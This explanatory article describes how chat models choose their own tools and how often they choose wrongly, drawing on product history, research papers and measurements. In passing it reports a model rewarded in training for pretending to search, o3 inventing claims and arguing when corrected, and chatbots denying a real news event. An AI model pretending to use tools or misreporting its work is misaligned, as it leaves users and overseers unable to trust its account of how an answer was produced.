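# Chat models that choose their own tools: what users can rely on and verify

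## What changed when chat models began to choose their own tools?

A chat model is a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, set up so that people can converse with it. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way. On its own, a language model has only the facts it stored while training on a large body of text. That text includes nothing after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. A model that replies from these facts alone is answering from memory.

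Companies get around the limits of a model's memory by connecting it to tools. A tool is a program outside the model that the model can call on, such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter, which runs short programs that the model writes. In 2023, ChatGPT users switched tools on by hand. By 2026, the model decided by default whether to use them for each message. Users no longer had to make that decision, but they lost some knowledge of how their answers were produced, which they had when they chose the tools themselves.

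### One question through the loop

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced the company's first tools, a language model can only emit text unaided, and some other process has to act on that text. A tool call is therefore also text, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its input in a format that software can recognise. The software around the model detects the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. A model "chooses" a tool by generating such a request instead of an answer. If the user didn't ask for the tool, this is unprompted tool use.

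Take the question "What is 15% of France's current population?" A chat model with a search engine and a code interpreter may handle it like this:

1. The product assembles a text for the model to read. It begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that often includes rules for using tools. Descriptions of the available tools come with it, and then the user's question.
2. The model generates a search request, with a query such as "France population 2026".
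3. The product passes the query to a search engine and adds the results to the text. Suppose that one of them gives 69 million.
4. The model generates a second request, this time a line of code that multiplies 69,000,000 by 0.15. The interpreter runs it and returns 10,350,000.
5. The model generates ordinary prose: about 10.35 million people.

The model, not the user, wrote the query in step 2, and real queries can differ from the user's question. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first send a search company "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reading the results, "CHS-114 conference 2025", a phrase that appears nowhere in the question.

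The model doesn't have to take this route. It could search for the population and multiply without the interpreter, take the population from memory and use the interpreter only to multiply, or do both without tools. If the figure in memory is an older one, say 68 million, the answer will be 10.2 million, which looks as plausible as 10.35 million. Every route produces a similarly worded answer, so users can't tell from the answer alone which one the model took.

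To check whether a model used a tool, a user needs the tool record, meaning whatever the product itself logs or displays about a tool call. For example, a small globe icon next to a ChatGPT reply indicates a web search, according to OpenAI's *Web search* (2025), a guide for people who use ChatGPT at work. A phrase in the reply such as "I looked this up" is not part of the record, because the model generated it in the same way as the rest of the answer.

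### From a menu to an automatic setting

On 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced its first tools and offered them to people on a waiting list. They were a web browser, a code interpreter and a set of plugins, which connected to other companies' services such as Expedia for travel and Wolfram for computation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dated log of changes to the product, show that users had to select these tools by hand. From 12 May, paying subscribers could turn on browsing or plugins in a settings panel and then pick the one they wanted from the menu of models. The code interpreter became available to all paying subscribers from 6 July. OpenAI removed browsing for most of that summer because it sometimes reproduced the full text of a web page on request. It returned on 27 September as a menu entry called "Browse with Bing".

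No single mode suited a question like the one about France. The interpreter's programs had no internet access, so they could not fetch the population. A careful user would look up the figure in the browsing mode and then copy it into the interpreter. The alternative was to trust the model's own multiplication. This was clumsy, but people who understood the modes worked well with them. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that June that he used browsing and the code interpreter every day but had not kept using any of the outside companies' plugins.

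Even when users had to select the browser themselves, the model could still reply without opening a page. Selecting the browser only made the tool available. From the first announcement, OpenAI described the browser as a model that "knows when and how to browse". The World Economic Forum's *ChatGPT's web search and the path to AI agents* likewise described how users could order a search, while ChatGPT also had its own rules of thumb for when one might help, for example on recent events.

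OpenAI ended ChatGPT's separate modes on 6 November 2023. *Introducing GPTs* (2023) acknowledged users' complaints that the model picker was a pain and announced that browsing, data analysis and image generation would all work without switching from that day. TechRepublic's *OpenAI DevDay* reported that the drop-down menu was gone and that ChatGPT now chose tools automatically. Business Insider quoted a subscriber who had tried the merged version early and found that it opened a browser, ran code or drew a picture as the conversation required.

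ChatGPT search followed on 31 October 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) explains that ChatGPT decides whether to search based on the question, and that users can click an icon to make it search. This arrangement has lasted since. OpenAI offered search first to subscribers, then to everyone with an account that December and to people without one in February 2025. ChatGPT's choice of whether to search, once part of an experiment for paying users, now affected the general public.

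Until then, chat models typically used a single tool for each message. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI (2025) released two models, o3 and o4-mini, that could use and combine every tool in ChatGPT. Both are reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they can call tools during that working. OpenAI had trained them to decide when to use a tool as well as how. In the company's example, a user asks how summer energy use in California will compare with the year before. The model might search for utility data, write code for a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result, and it could search again if the first results didn't provide enough information. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at the launch showed o3 a photograph of a 2015 physics poster, and it searched the web for newer work and compared the findings.

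OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT, but the practice it introduced, of models choosing their own tools, is now ordinary. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model on 5 May 2026, OpenAI listed "when ChatGPT decides to search the web" among its improvements, which suggests that the earlier decisions were not always good. The 2026 help page shows Search in the tools menu, set to "Auto".

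In September 2026 OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers from its fast mode to its slower reasoning mode and let them choose instead, but it did not make the same change to search. A month later it introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT. This model can begin an answer while its tools are still running and add findings afterwards, so the France example, in which every tool call finished before the answer began, no longer describes every case.

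### What a user knew by picking the tool

Someone who chose "Browse with Bing" in 2023 and typed the question about France could reasonably expect the model to search the web. The model could skip the search, but the question plainly called for a current figure. The user also knew which tool was available, so a percentage in the reply had not come from the code interpreter, which was a separate menu entry. And because the user had picked the tool for a particular job, they knew roughly what it had to do. OpenAI made this easier to check in May 2023, when it let users click to see the queries the model was sending.

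Users who moved the population figure from one mode to the other also had to look at it, which gave them an unintended chance to notice a figure of 58 million or one dated 2015. When the model chains the two steps together, the figure passes from the search results to the interpreter without any person handling it.

When the model chooses its own tools, users cannot know before sending a message whether a tool will run, or which one. They used to know because they made the choice themselves. Now they can find out only afterwards, from whatever the tool record displays, and they have to notice and understand that display.

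### What users get in exchange

One argument for letting models choose their own tools is that users need to know a lot to choose well. To turn on search at the right moments, a user needs to know roughly what the model's training data covered and when it ended. Until browsing returned in September 2023, ChatGPT was limited to data from before September 2021. OpenAI noted that when asked about the latest Oscars, ChatGPT would usually reply that its training data did not extend that far. An outdated population figure is harder to notice because it still looks like a valid answer. The users who most need a search often have the least reason to suspect it, so a menu that lets them turn it on doesn't help them.

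Some users also found that o3 took less effort to use. The blogger thezvi collected reactions from the model's first days in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*. One user, Mena Fleischman, likened o3 to its predecessor, o1, with several search results pasted in before every question. Fleischman conceded that good prompting could have got the same from o1, but said hardly anyone was going to do that every time. thezvi agreed, and added that asking had become less stressful because he no longer had to judge beforehand whether a question was likely to waste his time.

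The most favorable report was Willison's (2025) *AI assisted search-based research actually works now*. For two and a half years he had wanted a model that could do research by searching, but he found the 2023 versions untrustworthy because they invented details that were not in the search results. He had yet to catch o3 or o4-mini inventing details, and he rarely disagreed with what they searched for. In his best example, one of his programs relied on a software library that Google was phasing out. He pasted in the code and asked the model to find the replacement and convert the program to it. The model ran several searches and in 21 seconds produced a working version, using a library newer than its training data.

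This is a good example of what chained tools can do but a weaker example of unprompted tool use, because Willison had told the model to look up the documentation. He still left the name of the library, the queries and the order of the steps to the model, which is more than he could have specified without doing the research first.

These are impressions from keen and expert users in the first week or so. The models also reasoned better than earlier ones, so the reports cannot show how much of the benefit came from choosing tools well and how much from a stronger model. OpenAI's own figures do not show this either. The company reported that o4-mini, with a Python interpreter, got 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a demanding mathematics exam for American school students. That score measures what the model can do with the tool on problems where computing obviously helps, but not how well it judges whether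 an everyday question needs a tool.

Other early users were less pleased. Some wanted browsing off by default, thezvi reported, partly because they distrusted the results and partly because searches interrupted the conversation. The Decoder's *How to turn off ChatGPT's default web search* pointed out that users could force a search with one button but had to go into the settings to prevent one. Several people also found that o3, though better at using tools, stated falsehoods more often than they were used to and argued when they corrected it. thezvi preferred o3 for most purposes but thought the increase in invented claims was a serious practical problem.

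When these models search well, users may stop checking their answers. Willison wrote that he might now trust them enough to skip his own fact-checking when little was at stake. That is reasonable for someone who has tested such systems for years and looks at what they search for. In the same post, he refused to extend that trust to Google's Gemini app, which also searched automatically but did not show him its queries. He had asked both ChatGPT and Gemini for his latest blog post. ChatGPT displayed two searches and named a post from 22 April, while Gemini displayed none and named a post from 11 March.

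## How does a model decide whether to search, run code or answer from memory?

At each step, a language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability and then picks one, usually a likely one. One of these pieces is the marker that opens a tool call. For the question about 15% of France's population, a model might give a 70% probability to starting a search request and most of the rest to words such as "About", which would begin an answer from memory. Training sets these probabilities, and the company's written instructions shift them in each chat. Settings in the surrounding software can also force or block a tool call regardless of these probabilities.

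### Training on examples

A model can learn to use tools by training on text that includes tool calls where they help. Having people write these examples is expensive, and a person can't easily tell which words a model would struggle to produce alone. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write the examples itself. They used GPT-J, a small model by present standards, and gave it five tools: a calculator, a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a calendar that gave the current date.

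The researchers showed GPT-J a few handwritten calls for each tool and had it insert its own calls into ordinary web pages. Software ran every call and discarded those that had not helped. The researchers then trained GPT-J further on the pages with the remaining calls left in.

The filter uses the model's loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the words that actually come next:

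L(z) = −(w₀ log p₀ + w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + …)

Here z is the extra text, if any, that the model reads beforehand. The probability that the model then gives to the first word after the call's position is p₀, the probability for the word after that is p₁, and so on. The weights w₀, w₁, w₂ make the nearest words count most: they start at 1/3 and fall to zero after five words. A call survives if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

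L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss without the result. The researchers used the lower of two values for L⁻, one with no call and one with the call but an empty result, so that any help from the call's own wording did not count as an improvement. The threshold τ (tau) is the smallest improvement they accepted.

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "France has 69 million people, and 15% of that is 10.35 million." GPT-J generates a candidate call, Calculator(69 * 0.15), just before "10.35". The probabilities below are invented, and the losses count only the word "10.35", assuming the call doesn't change how predictable the other words are.

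| What the model reads beforehand | Probability of "10.35" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.01 | 1.54 |
| The call without its result | 0.02 | 1.30 |
| The call and its result | 0.80 | 0.07 |

L⁻ is the lower of the first two losses, so L⁻ − L⁺ = 1.30 − 0.07 = 1.23. The call passes if τ is 1 and fails if τ is 2. Suppose GPT-J also generates a search call just before "69". Without the search, it gives "69" a probability of 0.5, and the search result raises this to 0.9. This reduces the loss by only 0.20, too little to pass even if τ is 0.5. After training on pages like this one, the model will tend to use the calculator for the product and its memory for the population.

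The filter compares the model's predictions with the text of the web page, whether or not that text is true. If the page had an outdated population figure, a search that returned the correct one could make the page harder to predict, and the filter would discard it. Most of the scores that Schick and colleagues published still look sensible. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the figure, scored 2.08. A calculation that pointlessly divided 85 patients by 23, which was a percentage, scored −0.02. But a search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92, although it returned facts about a 1971 pop single that had nothing to do with the page.

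Even after this training, a setting outside the model strongly affected how often it used tools. With the usual method, which picks the single most likely next piece of text, Toolformer called a tool for 8.5% of the questions in one test set. When the researchers let a call begin whenever its opening marker was among the ten most likely pieces, the rate rose to 100% and the share of correct answers rose from 19.3% to 26.3%.

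Toolformer became less selective when it was set to call tools more often. In another test, which asked for missing facts, it used tools for 40.3% of the items under the usual method. It answered 44.3% of the remaining items correctly from memory, compared with 34.9% of all items when it had no tools, so it was skipping the tool more often on facts it knew. Under the looser setting, it used tools for 98.1% of the items, and this pattern disappeared.

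Of Toolformer's five tools, translation is the one chat users are least likely to encounter today. On a test with English passages, Toolformer's base model, GPT-J, answered 1.3% of questions correctly when they were in Hindi and 23.9% when they were in English. Current chat models learn from text in many languages and normally translate as part of generating the answer. The system prompt for Claude Opus 5 lists web search and code execution among the features users can switch on, but not translation. A translated answer therefore usually comes without a tool call or a record of one.

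### Training on rewards

Toolformer couldn't pass one tool's result to another, and in tests the researchers allowed it one call per question. Later researchers turned to reinforcement learning. The model attempts whole tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better ones more likely, so no one has to mark where a tool would help.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this method for search in *Search-R1*. They told the model in the prompt that it could call a search engine if it lacked some knowledge, search any number of times, and answer directly if it needed nothing further. They deliberately avoided pushing it to search. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so "10,350,000" would score 0 if the reference was "10.35 million". Searches did not count toward the reward, but the software capped the number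 of rounds.

The number of searches rose during training. The larger of the two trained models, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), averaged 43.1% across seven question sets. A model of the same size that received search results for every question but did not have this training averaged 30.4%. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also used reinforcement learning and gave the model no worked examples to imitate.

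The arithmetic of the reward explains why searches tend to multiply. If a model would be right 95% of the time from memory and 97% of the time after a search, its average reward is 0.95 without the search and 0.97 with it. Training therefore favors the search, however slow it is for so small a gain. A price per call changes this. Suppose the developers subtract 0.05 from the reward for each search. With invented chances of success, the average rewards would be:

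| Question | No search | One search | Two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, searches free | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Easy, 0.05 per search | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Hard, searches free | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Hard, 0.05 per search | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

With the search penalty, the best policy is to answer the easy question from memory and search once for the hard one. But if the penalty is 0.50, searching for the hard question lowers the average score to 0.20, so the model does better by guessing. A single penalty also treats all mistakes alike. Someone settling a bet may be happy to skip a search to save a few seconds, while someone asking about a drug dose would probably want the extra search even if it improved accuracy by only two percentage points.

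Neither Toolformer nor Search-R1 had such a penalty. Schick and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that Toolformer ignored how much computation a call required. A call did have to provide a minimum benefit, set by the threshold τ, but they chose τ for each tool to get enough training examples.

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use code in roughly the way Search-R1 was trained to use search, but they began with examples. They took written solutions to mathematics problems, replaced the hand calculations with code and its output, and discarded any solution that ended in a wrong answer. They trained the model on these examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one. They gave no extra credit for code that ran without errors, partly so that the model couldn't earn points without solving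 the problem.

ReTool, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use a code interpreter, scored 67.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam. The same base model scored 40.0% after longer training without an interpreter. By the end of training, nearly 98% of ReTool's answers contained code. The answers were also about 40% shorter than before reinforcement learning, because a few lines of code replaced long written calculations. The reward did not favor short answers.

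Running code almost every time is probably a good habit for competition mathematics. But ReTool's training included no questions for which code is useless, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, so it could not teach the model to recognize them. Search-R1 has the same weakness, because all its training questions asked for facts that a Wikipedia search might supply. A chat product gets all kinds of messages, so its developers have to choose a mixture of training questions as well as a reward. Both affect how readily the model uses a tool.

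This approach was still in use in 2026, when *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* retrained ReTool as a baseline, with a prompt that let the model write code "selectively". Commercial developers also use reinforcement learning, which can reward the wrong behavior. For example, OpenAI's training rewarded GPT-5.1 for pretending to search.

### Written rules

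A company can change how a trained model uses tools by editing the text supplied before each message, such as the tool descriptions. A model advised to search for recent events will probably search less often than one advised to search for any factual claim. In 2023, Schick and colleagues found that whether Toolformer called a tool often depended on the exact wording of its input.

Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products. But according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the versions it publishes for current models are ones it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on. The published prompts therefore show which questions Anthropic considers unsafe to answer from memory, but only occasionally what Claude should do when it can search.

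The latest rules in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November 2026, put the model's reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026. For current news, or a question such as who holds a public office, Claude should give its most recent information, note that this may be outdated and point the user to web search. If it can't check a claim about events after the cutoff, it should neither confirm nor deny it. The same advice to search applies wherever newer facts could have replaced what Claude knows, which would include the population of France but not the boiling point of water.

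The strictest rule covers questions about over-the-counter medicines that the user says are for a child, unless the user is a health professional asking for work. If search is available, Claude has to find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If search is unavailable or doesn't turn up the label, Claude must not give a dose from memory and should refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The rule applies however likely training made Claude to answer from memory.

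Under Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026), Claude should call a tool that can supply missing information instead of asking the user to look it up. Claude Fable 5.1 must admit when it can't verify a specific figure, name or web address it gives, according to the rules on Anthropic's page for that model.

The instructions Claude receives when search is on have become public mainly through leaks. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) had to rely on a leak for the tool instructions that Anthropic had not published. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025), a post by Drew Breunig, found that Claude had previously searched only with the user's approval. The Claude 4 prompt encouraged it to search straight away if necessary.

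A more recent leak shows how much these instructions can change between versions. Breunig (2026) reported in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* that the rules for Fable 5 set rough numbers of tool calls: one for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The Fable 5.1 prompt replaced these numbers with a single instruction to use as many calls as needed to answer well, and no more. Breunig suspected that the earlier model had followed the numbers too literally, but also thought Anthropic might have trained the newer model specifically for this task. If he is right about the training, the written rule became shorter because training had already taught the model how many calls to make.

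### Settings and routers

Outside developers build many chat products, and their software sends messages to a company's model through an API. OpenAI's API has a setting called tool_choice. On "auto", the model may call a tool or answer directly. On "required", it must make at least one call, and on "none" it can't make any. Requiring a call doesn't guarantee that the model will choose the right tool. Given both a search engine and a code interpreter, a model could satisfy the setting by running code to multiply a population of 68 million by 0.15, without searching to check the population it recalled from memory. A developer can prevent this by naming the tool the model must use.

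Several examples in OpenAI's guide to web search use the "auto" setting, which lets the model decide whether to search based on the input. Developers using Chat Completions, an older part of the API, get a special model that searches before every reply. To let the model decide, they must move to the newer interface, where they can also restrict searches to stored pages, which may not include today's version of a page. People using the finished product normally see none of these settings, so two apps built on OpenAI's models may treat the same question differently for reasons their users can't discover.

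OpenAI charges developers for each search. This fee resembles the price per call in the earlier example, but it affects the model's choices only if OpenAI also penalized searches during training, or if a developer responds to the bill by changing the instructions or settings.

ChatGPT has also had a router, a component that selects which model gets a message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the technical report released with the model in August 2025, describes a router that chose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. The choice depended on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on usage data, including when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct.

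After the router picked a model, that model still had to decide whether to call a tool. The router's choice could affect this decision because models differ in what they can do with a search and in how much they know. In the API, for example, only reasoning models can open a page from the results or look for a phrase within it. On a test of short factual questions without web access, the fast model answered 46% correctly, the reasoning model 55% and the smaller reasoning model 22%, according to the card. Smaller versions took over when users reached their usage limits, so the same question could then depend more on a search.

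A router that learns from user preferences can also learn to favor errors that users don't notice. If people prefer a quick, confident reply and don't notice that it is out of date, their choices will count in favor of the model that gave it. OpenAI's measurements of correctness work against this, but the card doesn't explain how the router balanced correctness against preference. OpenAI planned from the start to merge the models into one, and Plus and Pro subscribers now choose the reasoning mode themselves.

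### What companies do not disclose

The research papers give their reward formulas, but companies reveal much less about the products people use. OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5's reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and that it trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when answering from memory. In the GPT-5 system card's account of training, OpenAI does not say how it rewarded tool calls or whether it penalized each call. The card also lists the factors that the router considered, but not their weights.

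Anthropic's omission is easier to identify because the company publishes so much of the surrounding text. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) includes Fable 5.1's description of its instructions, in which the core prompt came first, followed by blocks for whichever features were on, including guidelines for web search and citations. This description is generated text and could be wrong, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that chats with search turned on use other versions of the prompt.

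Changes in a model's behavior are hard to explain when its prompts and rewards are unpublished. If Claude begins to search less after an update, the cause could be a new reward, a shorter instruction or a different description of the search tool. Outsiders can count the searches, but they can't tell which of these changed.

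## How often does the model make the wrong choice?

On 3 January 2026, United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A few hours later, when major sites had already reported the news, the magazine Wired asked several chat products about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and insisted that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. On 5 January, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question. This time it searched the web and answered correctly, according to the center's article in the Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

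Perplexity, whose product answers questions using web searches, did no better that day. It rejected the premise of Wired's question, said Maduro was president "as of late 2025" and suggested that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. A company spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the flag caused the system to use less computing power on the question, so the answer may have been based on old data. The person asking had no way to know about the flag, and the answer implied that they had fallen for a hoax.

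Wired called such answers "expected behavior", because the knowledge cutoff for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed, arguing that if the cutoff were the cause, ChatGPT would have been wrong on 5 January too, because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The center concluded that ChatGPT decides inconsistently when to search. It called a skipped search on a plain question about current events a "product defect", because OpenAI advertises automatic search. It also argued that telling users to expect such failures makes them responsible for a choice they cannot see or control.

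Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, blamed the technology itself in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. He had told Wired that without additions, language models are "inevitably stuck in the past". That is true of a model on its own, but people use ChatGPT with a search engine attached. Marcus also noted that Claude and Google had handled the news correctly, although their models also have cutoffs, which supports the Tow Center's explanation more than his.

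He found ChatGPT's answer corrected within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. If so, the Tow Center's retest shows less than it seems to, because a patch for one story doesn't help with the next. But Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, published its own test on 5 January and still found ChatGPT's answer ambiguous, while most other chatbots were accurate. These mixed results from about the same time look more like inconsistent searching than a complete fix.

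### Need and utility

One failure on a big news day says little about how often models choose wrongly. To count wrong choices, researchers have to find out what would have happened if the model had chosen differently. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, did this by running each question under three conditions:

1. The model had no tool.
2. The model had to use the tool.
3. The model had the tool and decided for itself whether to use it.

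The first two conditions show what the right decision was, and the third shows what the model did. Wu and colleagues scored every answer from 0 to 1. A model needs the tool for a question x if its score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. The utility of the tool is the difference it makes:

Δ(x) = (score with the tool) − (score without the tool)

A positive Δ means the tool improved the answer, and a negative Δ means the tool made it worse. Because no score can exceed 1, Δ can't be larger than 1 minus the score without the tool. If a model already scores 0.9 from memory, a search can raise the score by at most 0.1 but could lower it by as much as 0.9.

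A model can also need a tool that turns out to be useless. Suppose a model's figure for the population of France is out of date, and its search returns an equally outdated page. The model needed help, but the search had zero utility. Utility is much harder to predict than need, because need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the tool returns and what the model does with it.

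Wu and colleagues tested seven models: six open ones, which anyone can download and run, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model faced six tasks, three with a search engine and three with a calculator. In the "entity" task, the model had to write a paragraph about each of 500 names taken from real ChatGPT conversations. Many were obscure, and 238 had no Wikipedia page. For one of them, "CDA01", the search engine returned pages about an electrical sensor. Another model, GPT-4o, split each paragraph into separate claims and checked them on the web. The score was the share of claims GPT-4o judged correct.

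| Model | No search | Forced search | Own choice (share searched) | Ideal choices (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
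| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the names and scored no higher than it did without a search engine. With ideal choices it would have searched for only slightly more, 39%, so its main mistake was choosing the wrong names to search for. Among the open models, Mistral never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83, and the small Llama model always searched.

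Some of the models did show judgment about when to search. If GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had searched for a random 30% of the names, it would have gained about 30% of the benefit of forced search and scored roughly 0.66. It scored 0.72, so it tended to pick names for which a search was unusually useful. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85, exactly what the same calculation gives for random searching.

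However, no model could count on reaching the ideal scores. Wu and colleagues computed them in hindsight by keeping whichever of the two answers had scored higher, and some of the difference between the answers' scores is luck, especially for GPT-5.5, which they had to run with a setting that makes its answers vary. If searching made no difference and every answer scored either 0.8 or 0.9 at random, a single answer would average 0.85, but the better of two would average 0.875. So the gap between GPT-5.5's 0.85 and the ideal 0.94 overstates how much the model could gain by better judging when to search.

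### Five hundred questions, one model

The averages don't show how often forced search made an answer worse. Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's answers into low (at most 10% of claims correct), middle, and high (at least 90% correct) bands. They counted the model as needing help if its answer without search was in the low or middle band. The table shows which bands the answers moved to with forced search.

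| Without search, the model... | Moved up a band | Same band | Moved down a band | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed help | 154 | 188 | 8 | 350 |
| Already answered well | 0 | 102 | 48 | 150 |

Forced search improved 44% of the answers for which the model needed help, but made 32% of the already good answers worse. For example, GPT-OSS-120B got every claim right when it described the color "Sky Blue" from memory, but its answer after a search scored lower.

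If the model had searched only when it needed help, it would have kept all 154 improvements and avoided 48 of the 56 losses. It would still have run 188 searches that left the answer in the same band. Some of these probably helped a little, since 175 of them left the answer in the middle band, which is wide.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help with each question, without mentioning a particular tool. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had reported needing help. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed none. It also sometimes reported needing help when it didn't, or not needing help when it did, which led to both unnecessary searches and missed ones. A model's statement that it can answer without searching is therefore weak evidence that it can.

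The experiment differs from ordinary use of ChatGPT in ways that affect these numbers. The search tool returned only titles and short excerpts from five results, whereas a chat product may open whole pages. Answers were limited to 512 tokens, a few hundred words. Because of both limits, the results may understate what search can do. However, the scoring probably favored answers taken from the web over correct but obscure facts from memory, because the judging model had to mark a claim as wrong if it was unsure. An answer without any checkable claims scored 0, so honestly saying "I don't know what that is" scored no higher than a paragraph of made-up claims.

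The judge's reliability is also uncertain. Three people reviewed its verdicts on 100 answers, and each agreed with more than 92% of them. But two of the three agreed with almost every verdict, and the third rarely objected to the same verdicts as they did, so Wu and colleagues treated the review as only a limited check.

### Calculators

Arithmetic avoids most of these problems. A calculator gives the same correct result every time, and a program can compare the model's answer with the true one without any judgment. Two of Wu and colleagues' tasks were multiplication, such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13 or the square of a number with up to 40 digits. When a model used the calculator properly on these tasks, the calculator usually eliminated the errors and did little harm. Several models called it for nearly every problem, including ones they could solve without it.

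The remaining calculator task, GSM-Hard, consists of school word problems whose small numbers have been replaced with very large ones. One asks how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs 2,287,720 blue bolts and half as many white ones. The model has to work out what to calculate before a calculator can help, and on this task calling the tool corrected some answers and spoiled others.

Gemma called the calculator for 94% of these problems and got 56% right. When Wu and colleagues counted only its earliest calls, up to 20% of the problems, and used its unaided answers for the rest, its score rose to 58%. The small Llama model called the calculator for 97% of the problems and got 2% right, compared with 14% under the same limit. It often failed to use the calculator properly, so calling it more often lowered its score. GPT-OSS-120B called the calculator for 31% of the problems and got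 65% right, the best score of the open models.

### Needless calls and missed calls

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted wrong choices directly. They had four small open models answer each question ten times without tools. A model counted as needing the tool for a question if it got any of the ten answers wrong. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call. The questions were 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

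The table gives each kind of wrong choice as a share of all questions.

| Model | Arithmetic: needless call | Arithmetic: missed call | Facts: needless call | Facts: missed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

In total, the models chose wrongly on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator for 2,085 problems but called it for only 526 of them, about a quarter. Qwen3-8B called it for three quarters of the problems where it needed help, but also for more than 1,500 where it didn't. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B had the opposite problem, failing to make needed calls more often than it made unnecessary ones, so a developer couldn't correct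 it simply by making it use tools more or less often.

These rates depend on a strict definition of need. A model that was right nine times out of ten without the tool still counted as needing it, so some "missed" calls would rarely have left the user with a wrong answer. The definition also doesn't account for whether the tool would help. A search doesn't always help with a popular misconception, for example, because many of them are repeated on the web. These models are also much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude.

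Stronger models also do worse when they have tools they don't need. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems on which GSM-Hard is based. They called a problem easy for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools. On its easy problems, GPT-5.2 scored 99.3% without tools and 95.0% when it could choose to use them. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 98.0% to 86.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception and improved slightly, from 71.0% to 72.8%.

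GPT-5.2 made only about one tool call for every ten easy problems. If those calls alone caused the drop, at least 40% of them turned a right answer into a wrong one. The tool descriptions in the prompt may also have interfered, even when the model made no call. Zeng and colleagues blamed the extra text that tools add to the model's input. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B's score on an expert-level science test likewise fell from 44.9% to 39.9% when it had tools.

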